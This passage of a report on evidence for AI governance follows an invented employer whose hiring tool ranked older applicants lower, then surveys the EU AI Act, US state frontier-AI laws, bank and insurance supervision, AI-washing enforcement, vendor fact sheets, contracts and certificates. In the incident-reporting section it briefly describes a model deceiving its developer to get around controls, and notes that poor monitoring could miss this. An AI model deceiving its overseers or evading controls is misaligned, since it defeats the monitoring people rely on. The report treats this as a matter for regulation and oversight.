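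The head of recruitment, who owns the risk, pauses the tool the same day. Recruiters now read all new applications without it, which takes just over five hours a day at two minutes per application. The software company searches its change history and finds the instruction of 3 March to "prefer recent experience". The tool was following its prompt, so it had not malfunctioned.

The company removes the instruction on 8 April. Two days later the employer runs March's applications through the changed tool, which passes 85 of the 500 older applicants (17%) and, as before, 20% of the others, so the ratio is now 0.85. The employer revises both assessments on 14 April and restarts the tool the next day. ISO/IEC recommends revising the assessments first, but nobody had done so before the change of 3 March.

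| Step | Record it leaves | What the employer would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Check finds a ratio of 0.60 | Test result with the counts for both groups | Any sign of a fault, since each rejection looks ordinary on its own |
| Owner pauses the tool | Decision with a name, time and reason | Proof that someone acted, and how quickly |
| Software company changes the prompt | Change-history entry: version 17 replaced by 18 | The cause of the fault, and which version ranked which applicant |
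| Retest gives a ratio of 0.85 | New results beside the original ones | Evidence that the change helped, and the names of the people it would have helped |
| Employer revises the risk assessment | New version, with the old one kept | The reason for restarting the tool, and the fact that the earlier rating was too low |
| Employer revises the impact assessment | New version, with the old one kept | A plan for the people whom the fault harmed |

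The retest is good evidence that the change helped, because the applications were the same and only the tool was different. It is weaker evidence that the problem is gone, because with only 500 older applicants, the tool's long-run ratio could plausibly be from about 0.69 to 1.05, and part of that range is below the limit. Even at 0.85, the tool passes 15 fewer older applicants a month than it would if it passed them at the same rate as other applicants.

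The employer therefore raises its likelihood rating from 2 back to 3, which takes the risk score over the board's limit. The board approves a three-month exception while more results come in, and the approval goes into the audit trail. The software company also agrees to compare age groups before every release, which can stop a bad prompt before it affects anyone.

The employer adds to the impact assessment what it will do for the people it turned away. It can use the retest to identify at least 25 applicants over 50 whom the March version held back and the new version would pass. It can invite them to a second review while some vacancies are still open.

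The employer also notices that "prefer recent experience" would have hurt people returning from a career break, whatever their age. Its monthly check covers only age, so the employer adds another check for this group.

The audit trail would have been much less useful without the assessments. If nobody had written down a limit of 0.80 beforehand, a manager could have decided that 0.60 was good enough. If no one had owned the risk, the tool might have kept running while departments discussed who was responsible for it.

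The employer could still write a missing assessment, though a late one would prove less. But it couldn't recreate a missing log. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording the work of AI software agents, stresses that evidence has to exist at the time of the action because nobody can reconstruct what wasn't recorded. If the employer had deleted March's applications, it would have had to wait for new applicants before it could learn whether the change worked, and it could never have found the 25 people.

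Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem at an invented healthcare provider, where an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes. Months after launch, staff discover that some patients with abnormal test results were followed up late. To find out whether the assistant contributed, reviewers need to know which version and prompts it was using, and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unedited. Ojewale and colleagues say that in many real organisations such details are scattered across suppliers' documents, software settings and emails. The provider would still have the patients' notes, but might be unable to tell how much of them a doctor had written.

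### Building the links into the work

The employer could connect its records by hand, for example by writing the number of the risk-register row on every monthly check. This takes little work, but someone has to remember to do it. Three papers from 2026 describe attempts to build the links into software.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, April 2026) adapts OSCAL, a NIST file format that the US government uses in approving cloud services, by adding 16 fields for AI. For each check, a file can record the measure, the limit and the reason for that limit, and identifiers for the risk, treatment, objective and policy behind the check. If a check fails, the software opens an item for someone to fix, and a reader can follow the identifiers from the failed check back to the policy.

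The researchers tested the format on a credit-scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 people. The data passed the gender check, with a ratio of 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80, but failed the age check, with 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. They then reweighted the data to reduce the difference between men and women but did not address age. The age failure remained visible as an open item on the list.

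The test also showed that well-linked evidence can still be unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give the gender ratio as 0.787, which would have failed the 0.80 limit, and they do not explain the difference. They justify that limit with the four-fifths rule but give no reason for the much looser limit for age, although they created a field for such reasons. An auditor with the files could spot both problems quickly, but the software flagged neither.

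The other test used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in whole-body scans. The software produced 37 results for patients of different ages and genders, each linked to its check. The test shows that the format can handle a very different kind of system, but the paper does not report the results themselves, so readers cannot tell whether the model was accurate for every group.

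Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested only the period before a system goes on the market. They left out live monitoring and incident reports, and no regulator or outside auditor tried to use the files. The lead author founded the company that develops the software, although anyone can inspect the code. In the employer's case, these checks would have caught the March fault only if the software company had rerun them when it changed the prompt.

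*Traccia* (2026) describes a platform for AI systems already in use. The platform adds hashes and model details to the record of each AI event. It also logs when an organisation completes a fundamental rights impact assessment, reviews a decision or handles an incident, and links each action to a particular version of the system. The platform supplies evidence for compliance work but does not replace it, so an organisation could log a poor impact assessment as complete.

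*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial product that monitors computers for attacks and uses a language model to choose responses. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products and is separate from the AI Act. Six engineers linked 30 risks to 65 controls, 25 policies and 27 of the 42 legal objectives on their list, leaving 15 objectives unaddressed.

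One chain links the risk that the language model behaves in unexpected ways to controls such as human approval for powerful actions, then to company policies and a legal objective. The supporting evidence includes the model's decision logs, records of human approvals and a report on a test of the off switch. An auditor can follow the chain from the legal text to records of what happened, which the employer would need to defend its claim of "human oversight".

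Most of the gaps the team found were in its documents. The controls usually existed, but nobody had approved the policy, filed the evidence or written down a deadline. However, the team judged its own controls, and three of the five authors work for the company that makes the product, so an outsider might have found more controls that did not work.

The map of the product's records contains 1,775 links. If it covers only the items the study counts, each item has about two dozen links on average. With so many links, an auditor may struggle to tell which control keeps a given risk low.

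The team also rehearsed reporting an invented security flaw to the authorities. They traced the flaw to the affected component and drafted the notice well within the 24-hour limit. During the rehearsal, they found three problems that would not have been obvious from the map: only one person had access to the reporting account, there was no template for telling customers, and nobody had written down how to get legal approval. They fixed all three that week.

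Koutidis and colleagues did not test the records with an outside auditor or customers, in a real incident, or on a second product. They expect their method to work for other products, but not to produce the same numbers.

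## What regulators ask to see

An inspector examining the ranking tool will probably begin with documents that should already exist, such as a description of how the tool works. The inspector can then demand further records, and the software company may have to report a serious fault before anybody asks. Some supervisors also want proof that controls worked, such as a year of monthly checks. A company can't produce that proof in a few weeks, as it could a good product description, because the checks have to be carried out over the year.

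### Documents that must already exist

From 2 December 2027, Article 11 of the AI Act will require the software company to write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV of the Act sets the minimum contents:

- the system's purpose, version and instructions for use
- the main design choices and the reasons for them, including what the system tries to optimise
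- where the data came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned it
- test methods and results, with measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- known limits, including accuracy for particular groups, and the means of human oversight
- the risk management system required by Article 9
- changes over the system's lifetime
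- the technical standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system in use

Most of this is description, which a capable writer could produce shortly before an inspection. The test reports are stronger evidence because named people have to sign and date them. The reports can also show what the company never tested. Before it released the March prompt, the software company re-ranked 500 past applications but did not compare age groups, and an inspector would find no measure of discrimination in the file.

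The software company may be unable to complete the file on its own. Under Annex IV, the file must describe how the company used or modified ready-made models from other firms, and the company remains responsible for the whole system even if it knows little about the language model inside. Punzi and colleagues turned Annex IV and Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for makers of recruitment tools. They note that makers of closed models keep technical details secret, and that even an open model can be too complex for anyone to explain how it reached a score. A better contract might give the company access to a closed model's details, but it would not make the model less complex.

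Article 17 requires the provider to set up and follow a quality management system, documented in policies, procedures and instructions. The system must cover 13 subjects, including design checks, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and who is accountable for what.

Under Article 18, the provider keeps the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs is six months. An inspector in 2036 could therefore read how the provider planned to monitor a tool it launched in 2028 but find no logs of what the tool did.

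The Act lets providers of recruitment systems check their own conformity, whereas makers of some other products need approval from an independent organisation called a notified body. Nobody outside the company therefore has to read the file before the ranking tool goes on sale, and the first outsider to read it may be an official following up a complaint.

Under the Act, a provider may conclude that a system in a listed area, such as employment, is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the provider must still document that assessment before selling the system, and a national authority may ask to see it. This exemption could not apply to the ranking tool, because the Act treats a system in a listed area as high-risk whenever it profiles people.

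Smaller firms can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and authorities should expect a less elaborate quality management system from them. The July 2026 amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which Orrick defines as companies too big to count as small or medium-sized, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

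A provider that breaches its main duties can ordinarily be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million rather than €15 million.

This relief does not excuse a small provider from testing its product. A firm with 40 employees can make a tool that ranks millions of people, so the length of the firm's paperwork is a poor guide to how much harm the tool could do.

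### Published safety frameworks

Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. The developer must review the framework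 at least once a year, and publish and justify any significant change within 30 days.

A large developer also publishes a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

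New York's RAISE Act, which has the same revenue threshold, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. Neither law will apply to the company that makes the ranking tool, but both may apply to the company that trained the language model inside it.

These frameworks are unusual policies because the law requires developers to follow what they wrote. A developer that promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, but skips one, breaks California law even if the skipped model turns out to be harmless.

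### Records that an authority can demand

Under the AI Act, a provider must give a national authority that makes a reasoned request the documents needed to show that its system complies. It must also hand over any logs it controls. The authority can get full access to the documentation and to the data the provider used for training and testing, remotely if appropriate.

The authority can get source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has already exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. In the March case, the prompt's change history and the test data would probably be enough. An inspector could learn much more about age discrimination by running the same applications through prompt versions 16 and 17 than by reading thousands of lines of code.

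The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can inspect the systems it supervises, both remotely and on site. Orrick explains that these include systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or another company in its group. If the ranking tool's maker buys its language model from an unrelated firm, a national authority will supervise the tool instead.

A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined separately, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This makes it risky to fill a gap in the file after the request arrives. The employer, as deployer, must also cooperate, so it needs to know which records it holds and which are on the software company's servers.

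US employers may have to keep records for longer than the AI Act requires. Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The invented employer planned to delete full applications after 12 months and log entries after two years, so it would need a different schedule for applicants in California.

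Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the state's attorney general demand information from a company after a complaint. The company may have to describe its system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and known limits, the measures it uses to judge performance, and how it monitors the system after launch. The description of monitoring is the most revealing, because a company that has never monitored its system will have little to describe.

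### What insurers have to produce

State regulators supervise insurance in the United States and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In March 2026, 12 states began trying out a set of questions about insurers' use of AI. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Request* (2026) lists the four parts of the set, called exhibits.

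| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | How much AI it uses | Which parts of the business depend on AI |
| B | How it governs AI and assesses the risks, as a narrative or a checklist | Mostly policies and procedures |
| C | Details of its high-risk systems | How it tests and oversees particular systems |
| D | Details of the data its models use | Whether a data source could cause unfair results |

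If an insurer chooses the checklist for Exhibit B, it can answer "yes" when asked whether it tests its models without giving the regulator a test to examine. An AI policy has the same weakness. Exhibit C is more useful, but a 2025 draft let insurers set their own criteria for high risk, so an insurer could leave out its claims software by classifying it as low-risk. Regulators should therefore compare the systems in Exhibit C with the totals in Exhibit A and ask about the difference.

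The NAIC later renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. State regulators can use it in their existing examinations or in a separate inquiry. As PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains, it is not a certificate, a rating or a new law, and the new name should reduce confusion about that. The NAIC points out that insurers must obey ordinary insurance law whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Completing all four exhibits does not excuse an insurer that overcharges someone.

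A speaker quoted in August meeting papers from the NAIC (2026) saw the supplement as part of a shift in focus from AI governance policy to how governance works in practice. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the commissioners then widened the pilot. Under the original timetable, described in Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, the NAIC would revise the tool in the autumn and adopt it in November 2026. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) included a 30-day comment period before that.

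*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for US state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers in September 2026 that examiners may use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many small lenders may face these questions before any federal ones.

### Reports owed after an incident

Article 72 of the AI Act requires a provider to collect and analyse data about how its system performs throughout its life. The provider's plan for doing this must be part of the technical documentation. Much of the data has to come from deployers, since the provider of a hiring tool, for example, can't see whether a recruiter hired the person the tool ranked first.

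Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, which can cover discrimination in hiring.

| Law | Event | Latest time for a report |
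|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act | Other serious incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

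The European reporting periods are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

If Article 73 had applied to the March fault, the employer's monthly check on 1 April could have started the 15-day period. The employer would have had to tell the software company and the authority immediately, and the software company's report would have been due by 16 April, one day after the employer restarted the tool. Under the Act, a provider must also inform the authorities before it alters a system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The software company would therefore have needed to keep prompt version 17 after it removed the instruction.

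The fault might not count as a serious incident. The ratio of 0.60 between the two age groups' selection rates is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but an employer can sometimes justify such a difference, for example if a job really requires recent training. A company that wanted to avoid a report could spend weeks discussing whether the fault qualified. The notes of that discussion would then matter, because they would show when the company first thought discrimination was likely.

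California's definition of a critical safety incident covers injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Few people outside the company could notice such deception, and a developer that does not monitor the model closely may miss it too. An absence of reports could therefore mean that the model behaved well or that the developer monitored it poorly.

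### Proof that controls worked

American bank examiners have long asked for this kind of proof. From 2011, their main guidance on computer models was a letter called SR 11-7. Under it, examiners expected banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, and to review it at least once a year.

That guidance no longer applies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced it. One of the two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the OCC's copy of the 2011 guidance the same day, along with the OCC's handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

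The new guidance, which applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, describes several kinds of evidence that a model works. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes should challenge it. Internal auditors usually judge whether staff carry out the bank's policies.

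The Federal Reserve no longer asks for an annual review of each model. It describes adequate documentation as helpful but sets no standard for it. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance covers conventional statistical models and some AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A statistical model that predicts loan defaults is covered, but a language model used for the same prediction may not be. Simple rule-based software is also excluded, however many customers it affects.

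The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The "Super Intelligence" in the title is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted following a recent executive order, and does not mean machines that surpass humans. The framework classifies a system by what could happen if it fails, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that helps staff write drafts.

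One of the framework's six pillars is "Assurance", which the OCC defines as evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. It includes testing, audit records, checks on suppliers and internal audit. The definition is close to what financial auditors call operating effectiveness.

The framework also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The invented employer's policy promises human oversight without saying which kind. The employer would need an approval for each rejection to show that a person was in the loop, or proof, ideally from a test, that someone on the loop could stop the tool quickly.

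Examiners were asking about this before the framework appeared. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine...*, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve staff question banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches. Few of the people ISACA polled could have shown them a tested shutdown process.

But Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and it mostly describes what a bank "may" document. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, has also told examiners to prioritize material financial risks and serious breaches of the law over concerns about policies, process and documentation, as quoted in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement and Supervisory Standards*.

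Gould has a point, since a bank can keep perfect files about a bad model and examiners can waste time on missing signatures. But material risks in an AI system are hard to find without records of how it performed. If a lending model starts to underestimate defaults, comparing its predictions with actual repayments could reveal the problem a year before the losses reach the accounts. The effect of Gould's instruction will depend on whether examiners treat such comparisons as financial evidence or as paperwork.

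The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which supervises auditors, found a similar gap in 2025 when it reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI. The firms had procedures for approving a tool before audit teams could use it, but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

An audit firm could therefore show that someone had approved a tool that picks out suspicious payments, but not whether audit teams caught more errors with it. The firm could find out by testing the tool on old accounts with known errors. It could also compare the findings of teams that did and did not use the tool, although the teams might differ in other ways.

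Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California asks developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not make them hire an auditor. An auditor who sees only the published documents could do little more than confirm that they exist, while one with access to internal test results could discover that a developer released a model before finishing the tests in its framework.

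### When a policy becomes evidence against its author

Regulators can compare what a company says publicly about its AI with its records. US authorities have brought several cases based on such comparisons, using fraud and deceptive advertising laws that do not mention AI.

In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, settled two early cases over investment advisers' claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. When SEC staff examined the firm in 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used the data and had built no algorithm to do so, but it continued to make similar claims for about two more years. Delphia paid $225,000, and the second adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 over other claims.

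In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that investors had put in more than $40 million believing that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did so by hand.

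In these two cases the authorities said that people were doing work that the company credited to AI. An employer that promises human oversight risks the opposite mistake, crediting people with work that AI does. If its careers page says that a recruiter carefully reviews every application, entries showing twelve-second reviews are evidence that the statement is false. An applicant's lawyer could use that evidence without having to prove anything about how the ranking tool works.

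The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has focused on companies that had too little evidence for their claims. It said that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In December 2024, the FTC said that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias.

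In its 2025 case against Workado, the FTC challenged the company's claim that its software could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. An independent test found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado had developed the software mainly on academic writing, so a dated test report that named the type of text could have shown its managers that the claim was too broad.

The employer's claim that it uses AI "fairly" is vaguer than any of these, and so harder to disprove. But if the employer announces that its tool passes older and younger applicants at similar rates and then finds a ratio of 0.60 in March, it should correct the statement at once, because from 1 April its records show that it was wrong.

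Even an internal policy can create legal risk. A court may order the employer to disclose it, and applicants could argue that the employer knew what a proper review involved and failed to do one. Some lawyers will conclude that a policy should promise as little as possible, which would lower the risk but leave recruiters without a clear standard.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

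State and federal officials are sending companies different messages. In November 2026, Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, called for greater accountability and warned AI companies to expect court action if they break state rules, according to *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules Will...* (Schroeder, 2026). The same week, Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that a White House task force wanted agencies to ease liability so that companies would disclose more.

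The task force's idea addresses a real problem, since a developer that expects every admission to end in a lawsuit has a reason to record less. But a broad exemption would also protect a company that discovers a danger, records it and does nothing. Limiting the protection to companies that promptly report a fault and fix it would keep more of the incentive to act.

### Where a recognised framework gives a defence

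Texas offers a limited version of such protection. Its AI law prohibits, among other things, developing or using a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through testing, through feedback from others, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

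Under this rule, a company needs more than a certificate to escape liability. It must also find the violation, and for that it needs evidence that a review took place. Companies that find a problem through testing do not need to follow a framework, which somewhat reduces the framework's legal value.

The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The company then has to state in writing that it has fixed the violation, provide supporting documents and change its policies to prevent a repeat. The employer's April retest would be good supporting evidence. The employer probably wouldn't need this defence for the March fault, because the Texas law requires intent and unequal results alone are not enough to prove it.

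To use the defence in Colorado's 2024 law, a company would have had to find and fix the violation and also follow the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Lawmakers repealed the law before it took effect, so companies that adopted a framework mainly for this defence never got to use it.

In the EU, authorities will presume that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements if it follows official European standards that cover them. An authority can still challenge this presumption with evidence that the system does not comply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption by itself. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law, so manufacturers should not have to follow two sets.

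Under California's employment rules, what the employer did matters more than frameworks. If an applicant claims discrimination, a court or agency can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. The employer could present its monthly checks, its decision to pause the tool the day it found the fault, and the retest. It would also have to explain why nobody compared age groups before the new prompt went live on 3 March.

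## What customers and boards ask to see

A customer can ask for almost anything before signing a contract, but for much less afterwards. Regulators can demand records years after a sale and fine a company that withholds them. The hypothetical employer can't do that to the company that makes its ranking tool. It can only buy from someone else, which becomes expensive once it has paid for three years and connected the tool to its recruitment system.

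### Questionnaires and fact sheets

Large buyers usually start with a questionnaire about security, privacy and AI, often in a long spreadsheet. Suppliers can answer many of the questions with just "yes", so buyers learn more by asking for a record.

| Question | Request for a record |
|---|---|
| Do you test for bias? | The latest test, with its date, the version tested and the number of people in each age group |
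| Do you control changes to the tool? | The last ten entries in the change history |
| Can you shut the tool down quickly? | The date of the last shutdown test and how long it took |
| Do you monitor for faults? | The list of known faults, with the dates they were found and fixed |

A supplier that does none of these things could answer "yes" to all four questions in a minute. Inventing ten dated changes would take longer, and the supplier couldn't later claim to have misunderstood the question.

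A fact sheet is a standard form that a supplier fills in once and gives to every customer. One of the most widely used in American local government comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group formed in 2023 and made up of more than 600 public bodies. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about what an AI system is for, how the supplier built and tested it, and how the supplier governs its AI. The coalition publishes many completed sheets in a searchable register, and suppliers have to submit one to join.

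In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined what suppliers write on these sheets. They collected 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each sheet on four subjects from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information) and settled disagreements by discussion.

Suppliers did best at explaining what their systems were for and where they should not be used, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. For training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another wrote only that the customer's staff had trained the model.

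Twenty-one sheets left out the performance results requested on the form. Eighteen of those named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. Other suppliers gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, without describing the data behind it. That figure means little by itself, because a tool that rejected every job applicant would also be right 90% of the time if one applicant in ten were suitable.

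None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a city could not use them to compare two products. When asked about performance, one supplier said its product cuts the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

The suppliers gave several reasons for writing so little. Anything they send to an American public body may become public under freedom-of-information laws, where competitors could read it. One described its methods as "our edge". Many also build on another company's language model and can't see how it was trained. Some suppliers suggested adding a standard answer for the most common models.

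Suppliers also treated the sheet as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, which makes sense when the register works as a marketplace. Some buyers encouraged this, including a city finance specialist who cared only about how the system solved the problem, not about the programming.

Vendors that use other companies' models have a good excuse for not describing the training data, but not for leaving out performance results. The maker of the ranking tool can run 500 old applications through its product and count the results, even though it can't describe the text that its language model learned from. Publishing those results would not reveal its methods to a competitor either.

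Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet is more useful for starting a conversation than for proving quality. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A city could then ask who does the review, how long it takes and how often the reviewer overrules the system. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and expect cities to also need trials, independent audits or their own tests.

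The study has stronger evidence that the sheets lack information than that conversation helps fill the gaps. The scores show what is missing from the sheets, though a well-tested product may score low because its maker wrote little. The case for conversation rests on interviews, mostly with people involved in the coalition, where the researchers also volunteered. Nobody compared what cities learned with and without follow-up questions. A small town with no technical staff may not know what to ask next, and the coalition mainly reviews sheets for completeness.

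A spoken answer also leaves nothing to check later. The employer should get the answers in writing and attach them to the contract.

### Contract terms

The employer already needs the right to export logs and to get advance notice of updates. It also needs an audit right, which lets it inspect the supplier's records or have someone else inspect them.

The details decide whether an audit right is worth having. Suppose the contract allows one audit a year with 60 days' notice, and the software company deletes its logs after 30 days. By the time the auditor arrives, the company will have deleted every log that existed when the employer gave notice. The employer's terms might therefore include the following:

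- **Logs.** The software company keeps them for two years (four for applicants in California) and exports them within five working days of a request.
- **Changes.** It gives 14 days' notice of any change to the model, prompt or settings, with test results by age group.
- **Faults.** It reports any fault that affects rankings within 72 hours, even if another customer found it.
- **Audits.** It stops deleting relevant records on the day it receives notice of an audit.
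- **Other suppliers.** It names the records that it can't get from the company behind its language model.

The term on faults lets the employer benefit from other customers' checks. If ten employers use the tool and only one compares results across age groups, the other nine will hear about any problem it finds within days. The last term is weak because a large AI developer is unlikely to open its records to the customers of a small customer. But the employer will at least know which records it would lack in a lawsuit.

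Audit rights are also expensive for the supplier. If a software company's 2,000 customers each sent an auditor for two days a year, the company would host 4,000 days of audits, enough to occupy about 18 employees full-time. Suppliers therefore prefer to pay one outside auditor and send every customer the result.

### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside certifier audited the supplier's AI management system and found that it met the standard. It does not show that any particular AI system is accurate or fair. A supplier can follow its own assessment process faithfully and still score a risk too low.

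The certificate also covers only a stated scope, so the employer should read that scope first. The software company could hold a valid certificate for a chatbot that its Dublin office develops, while a team in another city builds the ranking tool under no such system.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It builds on the general rules for certifiers, which require a two-stage initial audit, a return visit at least once a year and a full renewal every three years. The rules also require certifiers to be impartial, so they can't audit a management system they helped design. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know about the technology and how much time it must allow for the audit.

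National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow such rules. A certifier without accreditation can still issue a certificate that may look just as official. The employer can check the certifier's name with the accreditation body in a few minutes.

American software companies more often offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. They always cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but they don't include fairness to job applicants.

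In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, an accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | Design of the controls over a service | Design and operation of those controls |
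| Time | A three-year cycle with yearly visits | One date | A period, commonly three to twelve months |
| What the customer gets | A short certificate with its scope | The accountant's opinion and a description of the controls | The same, plus each test and its result |

Suppose the software company requires a second person to approve every change to a prompt. On 30 June a Type 1 auditor checks the software setting that enforces the rule and finds it well designed. A Type 2 auditor picks 25 of the 180 changes made since January and finds that engineers released two of them without approval through an emergency procedure. The employer could learn of those two changes only from the Type 2 report.

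Even a clean Type 2 report would not have warned the employer about the fault in March. The head of product approved the instruction to "prefer recent experience", so the approval control worked as designed, but older applicants still ranked lower.

The reports also go out of date. If the audit period ended in June and the employer buys the tool in December, no independent auditor has tested the controls over the past six months. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but this is only the supplier's own assurance.

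Public bodies in the FactSheet study used SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to whether a supplier was well run. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for a model's behavior, bias or suitability for a particular use. A buyer can therefore have an excellent report on a supplier's data protection and still know very little about its AI.

### The Delve case

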